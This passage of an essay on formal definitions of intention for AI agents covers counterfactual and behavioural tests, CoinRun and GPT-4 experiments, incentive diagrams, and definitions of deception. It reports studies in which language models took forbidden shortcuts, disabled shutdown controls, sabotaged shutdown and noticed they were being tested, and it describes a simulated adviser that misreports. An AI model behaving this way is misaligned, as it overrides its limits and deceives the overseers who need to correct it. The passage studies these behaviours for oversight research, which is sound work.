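The third version of the definition deals with chance. A spy in an enemy navy sends signals to lure submarines into a minefield. He intends them to go east when the minefield is in the east and west when it is in the west. Sometimes the signal doesn't arrive and a submarine picks a direction at random. If it sails into the minefield, the spy wanted this but did not intentionally cause it. The definition must therefore specify the settings of the exogenous variables in which the agent intends an outcome.

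Let $\pi$ be the agent's policy, $\mathbf{O}$ a set of variables and $\mathbf{e}$ a setting. The agent intentionally causes the values that $\mathbf{O}$ takes in $\mathbf{e}$ if there are a policy $\hat\pi$ in the reference set, a set of variables $\mathbf{Y}$ containing $\mathbf{O}$, and a set of settings $\mathbf{w}^Y$ for each variable $Y$ in $\mathbf{Y}$, such that

$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\mathcal{U}] \leq \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\mathcal{U}_{\mathbf{Y}_{\pi|\mathbf{W}}}]$.

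The left-hand side is the utility the agent expects from its own policy. The right-hand side is the utility it would expect from the alternative policy if some effects of its own policy were guaranteed. $\mathbf{W}$ is the collection of all the sets $\mathbf{w}^Y$. Each variable $Y$ takes the value it would have had under $\pi$ in the settings in $\mathbf{w}^Y$, and follows its normal function in all others. The setting $\mathbf{e}$ must belong to $\mathbf{w}^O$ for every variable $O$ in $\mathbf{O}$, and no smaller choice of variables or settings may satisfy the inequality. For Bob, $\mathbf{O}$ and $\mathbf{Y}$ contain only the payout, and the inequality is $6 \leq 10$.

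Under the rule about settings, whether Bob intended the payout can depend, oddly, on whether he is caught. Suppose his penalty is a one-in-five chance of losing 20, which is still 4 on average, and nothing else is uncertain. If we guarantee the payout only when he escapes punishment, refraining is worth $0.8 \times 10 = 8$, more than the 6 he expects from arson. The smallest set of settings therefore leaves out the one in which the police catch him. By this definition, if he is caught, he did not intentionally cause the payout, even though he wanted the money either way.

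### Outcomes the agent can bring about

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had defined intended outcomes differently. In their account, an agent intends to bring about a value of a variable if it intends to affect the variable, the value is possible under its action, and no other possible value has higher expected utility. This definition correctly implies that a surgeon whose patient dies in a risky operation intended to affect whether the patient lived, but did not intend the death.

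Ward and colleagues find two faults in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's 2018 definition of intention. Suppose a recommender can show an addictive video, which keeps a user watching for one hour. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app on, and the recommender gets credit for eight hours. Under the 2018 definition, the recommender intends the eight hours because that is the best possible outcome, even though it can't make anyone fall asleep. It also doesn't intend the one hour, although this was why it chose the video. Under the newer definition, it intends only the one hour. Minimality excludes the settings where the eight hours would happen anyway, because guaranteeing them there adds nothing. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had themselves noticed that when an action's results are uncertain, "hopes" often fits better than "intends", as with someone who buys a lottery ticket.

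The newer definition also ties intention to actual causation, which concerns whether one event caused another on a particular occasion. An event can cause something that would have happened without it. Suppose Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle, and Billy would have shattered it with his own rock if she hadn't. Suzy's throw still caused the bottle to shatter. Halpern's definition of actual causation handles this by letting us hold other facts as they actually were. Billy did not throw, and if we keep this fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives. As with intention, a cause must be minimal, so throwing a rock and sneezing does not count as the cause.

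Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. If the alternative policy led to the same outcome in some setting, guaranteeing the outcome there would make no difference, and the minimality condition would remove that setting. The two policies must therefore lead to different outcomes in every remaining setting. The converse is false, since Bob's fire caused the loss of Alice's car without his intending it. Carey is therefore wrong to describe the result as an equivalence.

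The agent's own model matters because people can cause outcomes without recognizing them. In a well-known philosophical example, Louis sets out to kill his uncle, becomes so nervous on the way that he loses control of his car, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. In Louis's model, the pedestrian and the uncle are different people, so he doesn't intentionally cause either one's death, although he wanted his uncle dead. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reach the same conclusion from his expected utility. The pedestrian was very unlikely to be his uncle, so Louis would have preferred not to hit him.

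An ICI, by contrast, depends on a model of the agent's actual environment. A principal who wants to know what her agent intends therefore needs a second model that represents the agent's beliefs, unless she can infer its intentions from its behaviour. Judging an agent only by its beliefs is also risky. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, points out that an algorithm could escape a finding of intent if it misjudged how likely a harmful result was. When they assess blame, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner are willing to use the beliefs an agent ought to have had, as in their example of a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading its warning.

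### Adding an effect and taking it away

The definitions so far take an effect of the agent's policy and add it to an alternative. Carey calls this additive intent. He also proposes a subtractive version, which takes the effect away from the agent's policy and asks whether the policy becomes as bad as the alternative. For an optimal policy $\pi^*$ and a worse alternative $\pi'$, there is subtractive intent to influence the variables in a minimal set $\mathbf{Z}$ that satisfies

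$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U}_{\mathbf{Z}_{\pi'}}] \leq \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\mathcal{U}]$.

Without the payout, burning the garage is worth −4, less than leaving it alone. Without the penalty, it is worth 10. Bob therefore has subtractive intent to influence the payout but not the penalty, the same result as for additive intent. Subtractive intent is closer than additive intent to an ICI, since both subtractive intent and an ICI start from the optimal policy and remove an effect. But an ICI requires only that utility change, whereas subtractive intent requires it to fall to or below the utility of the alternative.

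When the effects of a decision simply add up, as Bob's do, the two versions agree. They can disagree when one effect is useful only in combination with another. The recommender, for example, gets 4 clicks from apolitical posts, whatever the user's opinion. Political posts get 6 clicks if they polarise her and would get 3 if they didn't. To test for additive intent, we guarantee that she becomes polarised and show her apolitical posts. These still get only 4 clicks, fewer than the 6 from political posts, so the recommender has no additive intent to influence her opinion. To test for subtractive intent, we show her political posts but keep her opinion unchanged. These get 3 clicks, fewer than the 4 from apolitical posts, so the recommender has subtractive intent.

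The subtractive verdict seems right, because the recommender would not have chosen political posts if they didn't polarise the user. The additive test misses this because polarisation is no use without political posts. Ward and colleagues argue that their definition captures instrumental goals. Their example is a robot that must obtain beans, work an espresso machine and resist being switched off to fetch coffee. If any of these steps were guaranteed, the robot could skip it, so it intends all of them. The recommender has no separate step to skip, since the same posts polarise the user and earn the clicks.

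### What the diagram leaves out

A diagram permits intent, whether additive or subtractive, under the same condition as an ICI, which is that a directed path runs from the decision through the variable to a utility node. Without such a path, guaranteeing the variable's value makes no difference, so the variable can't belong to a minimal set. When there is such a path, the copying model from the ICI proof provides an example of intent, because guaranteeing that the variable is 1 makes choosing 0 as good as choosing 1.

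So a design that removes the path removes both the ICI and the intent. For example, if a recommender has a path-specific objective that leaves out the user's opinion, it cannot intend to influence that opinion.

But the diagram cannot show the difference between the payout and the penalty. Both lie on a path from Bob's decision to his utility, so the diagram allows that he intends either or both. It rules out intent only for Alice's car, which has no path to his utility. If Bob were fond of Alice and hated wrecking her car, we would have to add an arrow from the car to his utility, and the diagram would then allow that he intends to wreck it. We need the numerical values of his utility to see that he would rather not.

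### Harm that the agent foresees

Bob didn't intend to destroy Alice's car, but that may not be much of an excuse, since he knew it would happen. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, gives a more serious example. A man puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance, knowing that the passengers will almost certainly die if it explodes. In the version in Ashton (2021), *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, the man owns the plane. The payout is worth 100 to him, going shopping instead is worth 1, and the deaths have a utility of $k < 0$.

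Planting the bomb is worth $100 + k$ to the arsonist. If the payout were certain anyway, shopping would be worth 101, so he intends the payout. If the deaths were certain anyway, shopping would be worth $1 + k$, which is less than $100 + k$ whatever $k$ is. So he does not intend to kill anyone under the counterfactual definitions, however little he minds the deaths.

Lawyers call the kind of intention in these definitions direct intent, and use the term oblique intent for side effects the agent foresees. In England and Wales, a jury may infer the intention needed for murder if death or serious injury was a virtually certain result of the defendant's actions and he knew this. The American Model Penal Code distinguishes acting purposely from acting knowingly, which covers results the agent is aware are practically certain.

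In Ashton's formal version, an agent obliquely intends a side effect if its probability exceeds some threshold, either given the action or given that the agent achieves what it directly intends. The second condition covers a bomb that explodes only 1.5% of the time. The passengers will probably live, but they are certain to die if the owner gets his payout. Neither condition refers to the agent's utility function, so oblique intent may be easier to establish for an algorithm. The definition also covers trivial side effects, such as the bomber not going shopping.

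The philosophical doctrine of double effect keeps the narrower notion of intention. As Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner state it, an action is permissible if the agent intends its good effects, does not intend the bad ones as an end or as a means, and the good outweighs the bad. This excuses a surgeon who must injure a patient to save her life, if we count the injury as a side effect rather than a means. It doesn't excuse the bomber, since an insurance payout doesn't outweigh the passengers' lives. The law on oblique intent also condemns him, but for a different reason.

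Without exceptions, oblique intent would cover people who should not be condemned. The legal scholar J. C. Smith considered a father who throws his child from a burning house, knowing that the fall will seriously injure her but that the fire would kill her. Smith proposed that nobody obliquely intends a result when his purpose is to avoid it. The surgeon needs a defence from outside the theory of intention.

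Ashton proposes seven requirements for a definition of intent that courts could apply to algorithms. Ward and colleagues summarise them in an appendix, and the table shows how they apply to Bob.

| Requirement | Applied to Bob |
|---|---|
| The agent must foresee that its action can cause the result | He cannot intend to destroy a car he doesn't know is there |
| The result need not be likely | He intends the payout even if the insurer will probably refuse |
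| The agent's own beliefs decide what it foresees | He can intend the payout even if his policy has lapsed without his knowledge |
| The agent need not succeed | He intends the payout even if the fire goes out |
| An agent that intends an end also intends the necessary means | He intends the fire as well as the payout |
| An agent can indirectly intend side effects | He obliquely intends the loss of Alice's car |
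| Intending a future result requires a commitment to the later actions that bring it about | He must be committed to filing a claim |

The second requirement prevents people from escaping punishment for attempting crimes that are unlikely to succeed. An assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to hit his target. The fifth follows an English case from 1960 in which a man bribed a mayor to expose corruption. The court held that he had intended to corrupt a public official, even though his purpose was worthy.

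Ward and colleagues say their definition satisfies all of these requirements except the sixth, which they leave out because they are defining direct intent. The recommender is a counterexample to their claim about the fifth, because polarising the user is a necessary means to 6 clicks, but the recommender does not intend it by their definition.

### Testing intentions instead of incentives

We could replace the incentive test with the condition that an agent intends only outcomes its principal wants. Suppose Bob's principal is a relative who will receive the payout and cares only about that. There is an ICI on Bob's penalty, which has no path to her utility, so he fails the incentive test under both the strict and the loose reading. He passes the intention test because he intends only the payout. The intention test gives the better result here if the question is whether he is pursuing what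 she wants. Most agents want to avoid some harms to themselves, and it would be strange to call them all misaligned for taking these into account.

The intention test also concerns outcomes instead of variables. The recommender passed the incentive test even when its principal disliked polarisation, because opinion was a variable she cared about. It fails the intention test under subtractive intent, since it intends to influence opinion and the result is a polarised user. It would pass under additive intent, which is a strong reason for a principal to prefer subtractive intent.

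But the intention test can miss minor motives that the incentive test would detect. Suppose Bob dislikes Alice and values the loss of her car at 2, and burning the garage is worth 8 to him in total. The payout alone is enough to explain the fire, because if it were guaranteed, refraining would be worth 10. Guaranteeing only the loss of the car would make refraining worth 2, which is less than the fire is worth. By the intention test, Bob therefore doesn't intend to destroy the car, and the subtractive version gives the same result. There is still an ICI on the car, because without its loss the fire would be worth 6 instead of 8.

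If Bob would have burned the garage anyway but could have moved the car out first at no loss to himself, spite is the only reason he didn't move it. Adding that option to the reference set means Bob now counts as intending the car's loss, because burning the garage after moving the car is worth 6, and guaranteeing the car's loss raises this to 8.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give similar advice. In one of their examples, a man saves one person instead of two because saving two would ruin his new shoes. He counts as intending to protect his shoes only if we compare his choice with saving two, not just with doing nothing. A principal who uses the intention test should therefore include in the comparison the less harmful alternatives she would have preferred.

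If Bob doesn't care about the car at all, neither test flags him for its loss, even when his principal is Alice's friend, because he has no ICI on the car and doesn't intend to destroy it. Adding oblique intent would flag him, because he knew the car would burn. It would also flag the surgeon, so the principal would still have to decide which side effects she accepts. And it would miss any harm the agent doesn't foresee. Ashton notes that some reinforcement learning algorithms never explicitly predict the results of their actions. A principal would have to assess the harm itself for these algorithms, as with Carey's impact incentives.

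## Reading intentions from behaviour in a game agent and in GPT-4

To say what Bob intended, we had to know what he wanted and believed. A principal usually can't look these up for a trained neural network. *The Reasons that Agents Act* therefore offers a second definition of intent, which an observer can apply without knowing the agent's utility function. The observer guarantees an outcome in advance and checks whether the agent changes its behaviour. Suppose the insurer promises to pay Bob whether or not his garage burns. If he then leaves the garage alone, he was going to burn it to get the money.

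### Policy oracles

A policy oracle describes how an agent would adapt to changes in its environment. It is a function $\Gamma$ that takes an intervention in a model $M$ and returns the policy the agent would follow after it. The model need not include the agent's utility. Let $\pi = \Gamma(M)$ be the agent's policy when nobody intervenes. As in the definition of subjective intent, $\mathbf{Y}$ is a set of variables that includes the outcome in question, and $\mathbf{W}$ lists the settings in which we guarantee them. The agent behaviourally intends the outcome if

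$\Gamma(M_{\mathbf{Y}_{\pi|\mathbf{W}}}) \neq \Gamma(M)$

for some minimal choice of variables and settings. In the model on the left, each variable in $\mathbf{Y}$ takes the value that $\pi$ would have given it, whatever the agent now does.

Ward and colleagues prove that behavioural and subjective intent coincide if the agent is robustly optimal, meaning it maximizes expected utility after every intervention, and if it prefers $\pi$ to an alternative only when $\pi$ is strictly better.

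To prove one direction, suppose the agent switches to another policy $\hat\pi$ when we guarantee $\mathbf{Y}$. The guarantee doesn't change what $\pi$ is worth, since $\pi$ would have produced the same values anyway. Because the agent is robustly optimal, $\hat\pi$ must now be worth at least as much as $\pi$ was before, which is the condition for subjective intent. For the other direction, suppose this condition holds. If $\hat\pi$ is now worth more than $\pi$, the agent must switch. If they are worth the same, a robustly optimal agent could either switch or keep $\pi$, and the second assumption makes it switch.

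With a guaranteed payout, Bob strictly prefers to leave the garage alone. If there were no penalty for arson, he would get 10 whether or not he burned the garage, so he might still burn it. The test would then miss his intention without the second assumption.

The first assumption matters more. It requires the agent to learn of the intervention and to understand its consequences as the observer does. Otherwise an agent might carry on because it hadn't noticed the guarantee, or change course because it had misread it. An observer can also go wrong by knowing more than the agent. Louis would stay at home if his uncle were certain to die anyway, so an observer whose model treats the uncle and the pedestrian as one man could wrongly conclude that Louis ran him over on purpose.

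The definition applies to almost anything that adapts. If we warm a room with a second heater, a thermostat switches the boiler off, so by this definition the thermostat intended to warm the room. Ward and colleagues accept that the definition is very broad, and say it is more appropriate the better we can describe a system as maximizing utility.

The behavioural test misses our recommender's intention to polarise its users, for the same reason the subjective definition does. We would learn more from the opposite intervention, which keeps a user's opinion fixed whatever she sees, because the recommender would then switch to apolitical posts. This intervention corresponds to Carey's subtractive intent, and an experimenter can carry it out just as well.

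### The coin at the end of the level

Ward and colleagues first applied their definition to experiments that Di Langosco and colleagues had published in 2022. The experiments used CoinRun, a two-dimensional video game in which the player collects a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. The player starts at the left end of each level, and the coin is normally at the right end. Di Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on these normal levels and then put the coin directly in front of it. The agent ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. Another agent, trained with coins in many positions, collected them wherever they were and stopped heading for the end when the coin was in front of it.

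Having a coin within reach does not quite guarantee that the agent gets it, but the agent no longer needs to travel to the end for one. The first agent still travelled there, so it had not been going right in order to get the coin. The second agent changed its policy, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it did intend to get the coin.

A causal influence diagram of the training task would not have shown this difference. If the utility node is a reward for the coin, an optimal agent has an ICI on the coin, which is true of the second agent but not the first. While the coin was always at the end, running to the end earned the same reward as looking for the coin, so training could not favour one goal over the other.

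The experiment shows only that the coin alone wasn't a sufficient reason for the first agent's policy. The coin might still have been one of several reasons, as each payout was when Bob had two insurance policies. To find such an intention, we would have to guarantee all the reasons together. Ten candidate outcomes give 1,023 combinations to try, and Ward and colleagues acknowledge that checking all of them is infeasible in practice.

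### Conversations with GPT-4

To test a language model, Ward and colleagues treated the prompt as the environment and a change to the prompt as an intervention. They counted the model's policy as changed if the meaning of its reply changed.

In the first dialogue, a user tells GPT-4 that he may be having a heart attack and asks whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 tells him to call the emergency number and not to treat himself. When he adds that an ambulance is on its way, GPT-4 advises him to chew an aspirin unless he is allergic. The researchers take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended its first reply to get him to seek medical help.

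In the second experiment, the researchers instructed GPT-4 to get the user to say "banana" once. When the user asked about breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It agreed if the user had already suggested a banana but kept hinting if the user had suggested an apple, so it wasn't trying to get the user to name just any fruit. The researchers then added an intermediate goal by telling GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 hinted at a fruit that monkeys like, and once the user had mentioned a monkey, it moved on to the banana. In the written reasoning the researchers had asked for, it described "monkey" as a step towards "banana".

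Applied naively, the test gives the wrong result in the third dialogue. A user asks GPT-4 to translate a French text containing instructions for making the explosive C-4, and GPT-4 translates it. When the user adds that he already knows how to make C-4, GPT-4 refuses. The test then implies that GPT-4 translated the text in order to teach him to make explosives, since it refused once his knowledge was guaranteed.

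Ward and colleagues give two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case it resembles Louis, who didn't recognise his uncle. Or it may already have known, and the explicit mention led it to put being harmless ahead of being helpful. They think teaching him might then count as intentional. But under either explanation, GPT-4 refused for some reason other than the user no longer needing to be taught, so the refusal is not evidence that teaching him was its purpose. A control prompt in which the user named C-4 without claiming to know how to make it would help separate the effect of the name from the effect of that claim.

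This difficulty applies to language models in general. In a causal model, one can set a variable without changing anything upstream of it. But adding a sentence to a prompt also gives the language model new evidence about the user, the task and the kind of conversation. Even the heart attack dialogue is open to this objection, because an ambulance being on its way changes what counts as good medical advice.

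Each of these dialogues is a single transcript, so they show that GPT-4 could respond in these ways in 2024, but not how often it did. A language model's replies can also vary with small changes in wording.

Ward and colleagues justified applying the definition to GPT-4 by arguing that it was approximately robustly optimal, since it adapted to many tasks. Later evidence casts doubt on this. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks with three to five blocks. In one task, a model had to build the tallest two-block tower it could. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but every measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. All eight models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger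 task than when they only had to estimate a height. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of its five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking any.

Everitt and colleagues use such gaps to calculate a score for goal-directedness. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they still fell short of what its measured abilities would have allowed. The researchers tested only the goal stated in the prompt. A model whose developer had trained it to give short answers might have been pursuing that goal too, so an apparent failure to optimize could be optimization of something else.

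### Why watching is not enough

Interventions take a lot of resources, so a principal might hope to infer an agent's intentions from records of its ordinary behaviour. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how far this can succeed. They assume that the agent maximizes expected utility and correctly predicts the effect of each decision in the environment where the observer has watched it.

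One of their examples is a medical system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Blood pressure is within a certain range in 40% of patients. The table shows what happens to 100 typical patients.

| | Recover with A | Recover with B |
|---|---|---|
| 40 patients in the range | 20 | 40 |
| 60 patients outside it | 20 | 20 |
| All 100 patients | 40 | 60 |

The system prefers B. Suppose a hospital wants to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which brings everybody's blood pressure into the range. Nothing changes for the 40 patients who were already in the range, and among them B leads by 20 recoveries. Nobody has seen how the other 60 respond to either treatment once their blood pressure is in the range. If all of them recovered with B and none with A, B would lead by 80 overall. If it were the other way round, B would trail by 40. The system's internal model could put the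 difference anywhere between these extremes and still fit all the data. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that reproduce the table exactly, one in which A cures 20% and B cures 80%, and another in which A cures 80% and B cures 40%.

Their first theorem gives the exact condition for ruling a decision out. In this simple case, where utility lies between 0 and 1, the agent observes nothing before it chooses, and its choice doesn't affect the variable $Z$ that somebody will fix at $z$, the agent is certain to avoid $d^*$ if and only if some alternative $d$ satisfies

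$\mathbb{E}_{d}[Y \mathbb{1}_{Z=z}] - \mathbb{E}_{d^*}[Y \mathbb{1}_{Z=z}] > 1 - P(Z = z)$.

Here $Y$ is the utility, and $\mathbb{1}_{Z=z}$ is 1 when $Z$ already has the value $z$ and 0 otherwise. $d$'s lead in the cases already seen must exceed the share of cases not yet seen. For treatment B, the lead is $0.4 - 0.2 = 0.2$, which is less than the unseen share of 0.6, so we can't rule out either treatment. If 90% of patients had been in the range, with the same recovery rates there, the lead would be 0.45 and the unseen share 0.1, so we could be sure that the system would not choose A.

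Watching the agent in several environments, with different variables fixed in each, narrows the range of beliefs it might hold. Telling it that some part of the environment has changed, without saying how, makes every decision possible again. The range also widens if the agent has learned a proxy for the utility we can see. If the medical system pursues its own concept of health, which is present in at least 90% of the patients who recover, B's lead by that concept could be anywhere from −64 to 82 patients in 100. Bellot and colleagues also show that behaviour can never establish whether a system believes its decisions are counterfactually unfair, because some internal model without unfairness always fits the data.

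The first CoinRun agent is an extreme case. The coin was always at the end of its training levels, so the share of relevant cases was zero. No number of recordings from those levels could have shown what the agent would do if the coin were elsewhere, so finding out required moving the coin.

### Removing the reason for an action

Two experiments from 2026 intervene on language models more systematically. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B walk through small mazes drawn in text. When a locked door blocked the way and the model needed a key to open it, the model picked up the key in all 100 runs. The researchers then removed the door, which guaranteed the open path that the key was meant to provide, and the model picked up the key in only 17% of runs.

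By the behavioural definition, this large change is good evidence that the model fetched the key in order to get through the door. The remaining 17% needs a different explanation. In the mazes without a door, 75% of the suboptimal moves went towards the useless key. A third kind of maze had two equally short routes, with a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, whereas choosing a route at random would give about half. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Their results suggest that a single action can come partly from a purpose and partly from habit, which a yes-or-no definition of intent doesn't allow for.

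Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, studied shortcuts that might matter more. They gave ten models seven kinds of office task in a simulated computer system. In one, the model has to keep a cloud service running when its budget falls short. It can scale the service down and request an extension, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Other shortcuts include disabling shutdown controls. They ran every task in eight versions, three times per model, for 1,680 runs in all, or 210 per version.

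In the basic version, the rules forbade the shortcut and the official route worked. The models took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs, and this rose to 37 when the researchers blocked the official route. Another pair of versions is a better test of purpose. The rules permitted the shortcut in both, but it helped to complete the task in only one. Making the shortcut useless lowered its use by 7.6 percentage points, from 17 runs to 1. Since permission was the same in both versions, the models appear to have used the shortcut mainly because it helped. Describing the task as critical made no difference to how often they took a forbidden shortcut.

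These averages combine very different models. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 runs with a shortcut, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took one. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that their results don't reveal a model's underlying goals. The comparison supports the claim that the shortcut served the task, but it can't show whether the model also wanted to keep control of the machine for some further end. Testing that would require completing the task for the model and seeing whether it still disabled the shutdown controls.

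Researchers know what simulated agents are trying to do, so they can check inferences about those agents' intentions in a way they can't with language models. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) compares driving agents by measuring their behaviour in counterfactual versions of the same scene. The results matched the agents' designs, which include one that disregards a pedestrian and another that drives cautiously, but nobody has yet compared the measure with people's judgements of intention. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) tests a model that is given half of an agent's path and predicts which goal the agent would pursue if its beliefs or desires were different. The model's top prediction matched the simulator's in 6–22% of cases, and its top five included the right goal in 33–47%. These rates are well above chance but too low for a principal to rely on when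 predicting a single agent.

### An intervention the agent does not notice

A test of intent compares two situations that should differ only in the outcome the observer has fixed. The comparison fails if the agent treats the second as a different kind of situation. The worst case is an agent that recognises a test and behaves well for that reason. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues searched their transcripts for signs that a model suspected a test and found 11 clear cases in 1,680. In one of them, a Gemini model wrote that it might be in a "possible red-teaming scenario" and took the shortcut anyway. Such a search can't find models that suspect a test without writing it down.

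A more ordinary problem is that the model may be confused. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues describe earlier studies in which language models often sabotaged their own shutdown. A later analysis attributed much of this behaviour to ambiguous instructions. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* sets out five design principles based on more than 20 test environments, and recommends ruling out ambiguity, conflicting instructions and confusion before drawing conclusions about motives.

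An agent's internal activations can sometimes show how it represented its situation. Arghal and colleagues trained a small network to reconstruct the maze from GPT-OSS-20B's activations. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the reconstructed one, so many apparent failures to pursue the goal may have come from an inaccurate representation of the maze. The evidence is only suggestive, because changing the activations in a single layer didn't change the model's moves. *Why did my model do that?*, a set of investigations into puzzling behaviour, uses open-source models because they allow a wider range of methods than models available only through an interface.

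These tests improve on a diagram by examining the agent that training produced instead of an optimal one. A principal could use them to apply the intention test from the previous section to an agent whose goals she doesn't know. She should treat a change in behaviour as evidence of intention only if she can rule out other causes, and the absence of a change proves little unless she has fixed the right combination of outcomes. A diagram can help her choose what to fix, since an agent can't intend to influence a variable that isn't on a path from its decision to its utility. But the diagram must include the utility the agent has learned. A diagram of CoinRun whose only utility was the coin would have given no reason to test the end of the level. The researchers found that it mattered by moving the coin and seeing where the agent went.

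## Two agents with the same diagram and opposite effects

The CoinRun agent was hard to understand because nobody knew which utility function it had learned. But a diagram can mislead even a principal who knows the agent's utility function exactly, because an arrow shows only that one variable influences another, not whether it raises or lowers the second, or by how much.

Suppose a patient's health is 1 if she receives a dose of medicine and 0 if she doesn't. The patient is the principal, and her utility equals her health. One of two agents, a carer or a saboteur, will decide whether she gets the dose. The carer's utility equals the patient's health, and the saboteur's utility equals minus the patient's health. Both agents have the same diagram, with arrows from dose to health, from health to the agent's utility, and from health to the patient's utility.

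The carer gives the dose and gets a utility of 1. If the patient's health were what it would have been without the dose, the carer would get 0, so the carer has an ICI on health. The saboteur withholds the dose and gets 0. If the patient's health were what it would have been with the dose, the saboteur would get −1, so it also has an ICI on health. We treat each agent's utility node as a score of the patient's health, as suggested in section one. Health is a direct input to the patient's utility, so both agents pass the incentive test on the strict and the loose reading, even though the patient gets 1 with the carer and 0 with the saboteur.

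### Every agent has an opposite

The same thing can happen with any diagram. Take a SCIM $M$ and replace the function of each utility node, $f_U$, with $-f_U$. Call the new model $M^-$. Each utility node still has the same inputs, so $M$ and $M^-$ have the same diagram, and a criterion that uses only the diagram must give the same answer for both. For every policy $\pi$,

$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathcal{U}^-] = -\mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathcal{U}]$,

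so the best policies in $M^-$ are the worst policies in $M$. Now suppose the principal's utility is $\mathcal{U}$ itself. An agent that is optimal in $M$ gives her the most that any policy could, and an agent that is optimal in $M^-$ gives her the least. If the diagram alone is enough to pass one of them, it is enough to pass the other. A pass of this kind is therefore compatible with the worst result the agent could bring about.

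Looking at the functions sometimes distinguishes an agent from one with the negated utility, but only by coincidence. An ICI depends on which policies are optimal, and negating the utility changes them. For example, a recommender that minimizes clicks would show apolitical posts, which get 4 clicks whatever the user's opinion, so it would have no ICI on opinion, while the recommender that maximizes clicks does. In the dose example, looking at the functions doesn't change the verdict.

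### Health or savings

An agent can also care about the same things as its principal but give them the wrong weights. Suppose it manages a client's household budget and must either pay for a treatment, which secures her health, or keep the money, which secures her savings. Let $H$ and $S$ represent her health and savings, so that paying gives $H = 1$ and $S = 0$, and keeping the money gives $H = 0$ and $S = 1$. The client's utility is $10H + S$ and the agent's is $H + 10S$.

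The agent keeps the money, which is worth 10 to it, because the treatment is worth only 1. The client gets 1 when she could have had 10. There is an ICI on savings, because the agent would get 0 without them. There is also an ICI on health, because the agent would get 11 if the client were healthy as well. Her poor health, like Bob's penalty for arson, is a side effect that the agent accepts but doesn't intend. Both variables are direct inputs to the client's utility, so the agent passes the criterion under either reading. If the larger weights were 1,000 instead of 10, the agent would still pass, and the client would lose 999.

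Carey acknowledges that the graphical criteria do not show the "strength of incentive present". He says that determining it requires detailed knowledge of how strong the causal relationships in the environment are.

A defender of the incentive test could say it was only meant to screen out agents that work on the wrong things, and that the principal can settle the weights separately. That use seems reasonable, but Bob also failed the test because he wanted to avoid a penalty his principal didn't care about, so it isn't a very accurate screen either.

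### One arrow for informing and deceiving

The direction of an agent's influence matters most when the agent exerts it by changing what its principal believes. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) studies a game in which an adviser sees a number that is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2. The principal sees only the adviser's report and then bets on the number. The adviser usually gains when she bets correctly, but one time in ten it gains more if she bets on the next number up (with 0 following 2). The adviser can tell when this is the case.

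Suppose a correct bet is ordinarily worth 1 to the adviser, and on the special occasions the wrong bet is worth 2. Honest reports then earn it 1 on average. Misreporting only on the special occasions earns it $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 2 = 1.1$, so the adviser misreports on those occasions. The principal wins 90% of her bets instead of all of them. She should still follow the reports, because guessing would win only a third.

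Now suppose that, on the special occasions, another adviser receives 2 if she bets correctly. This adviser always reports honestly, but it has the same diagram as the first. Both advisers have an ICI on her bet, which is a direct input to her winnings, so both pass the test on either reading. If we draw her belief as a separate node between the report and the bet, both pass on the loose reading and fail on the strict one. However we apply the test, it gives both advisers the same result, even though one informs her and the other misleads her.

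Separating them requires a definition of deception. Sahbane and colleagues use one that Ward and others had proposed in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). By this definition, an agent $S$ deceives a target $T$ about a proposition $\varphi$ if

- $S$ intentionally causes $T$'s decision,
- $T$ believes $\varphi$, and $\varphi$ is false, and
- $S$ does not believe $\varphi$.

Intention has the same counterfactual meaning as in Bob's case. Belief is also defined by behaviour. An agent believes $\varphi$ if it acts as though it had observed that $\varphi$ is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that $\varphi$ is false.

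Sahbane and colleagues illustrate the definition with a war game. A commander is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. He knows which, but his enemy doesn't. He defends or retreats, and the enemy sees his choice and decides whether to attack. The commander gets 2 if the enemy doesn't attack. He also gets 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. The enemy wants to attack only a weak commander.

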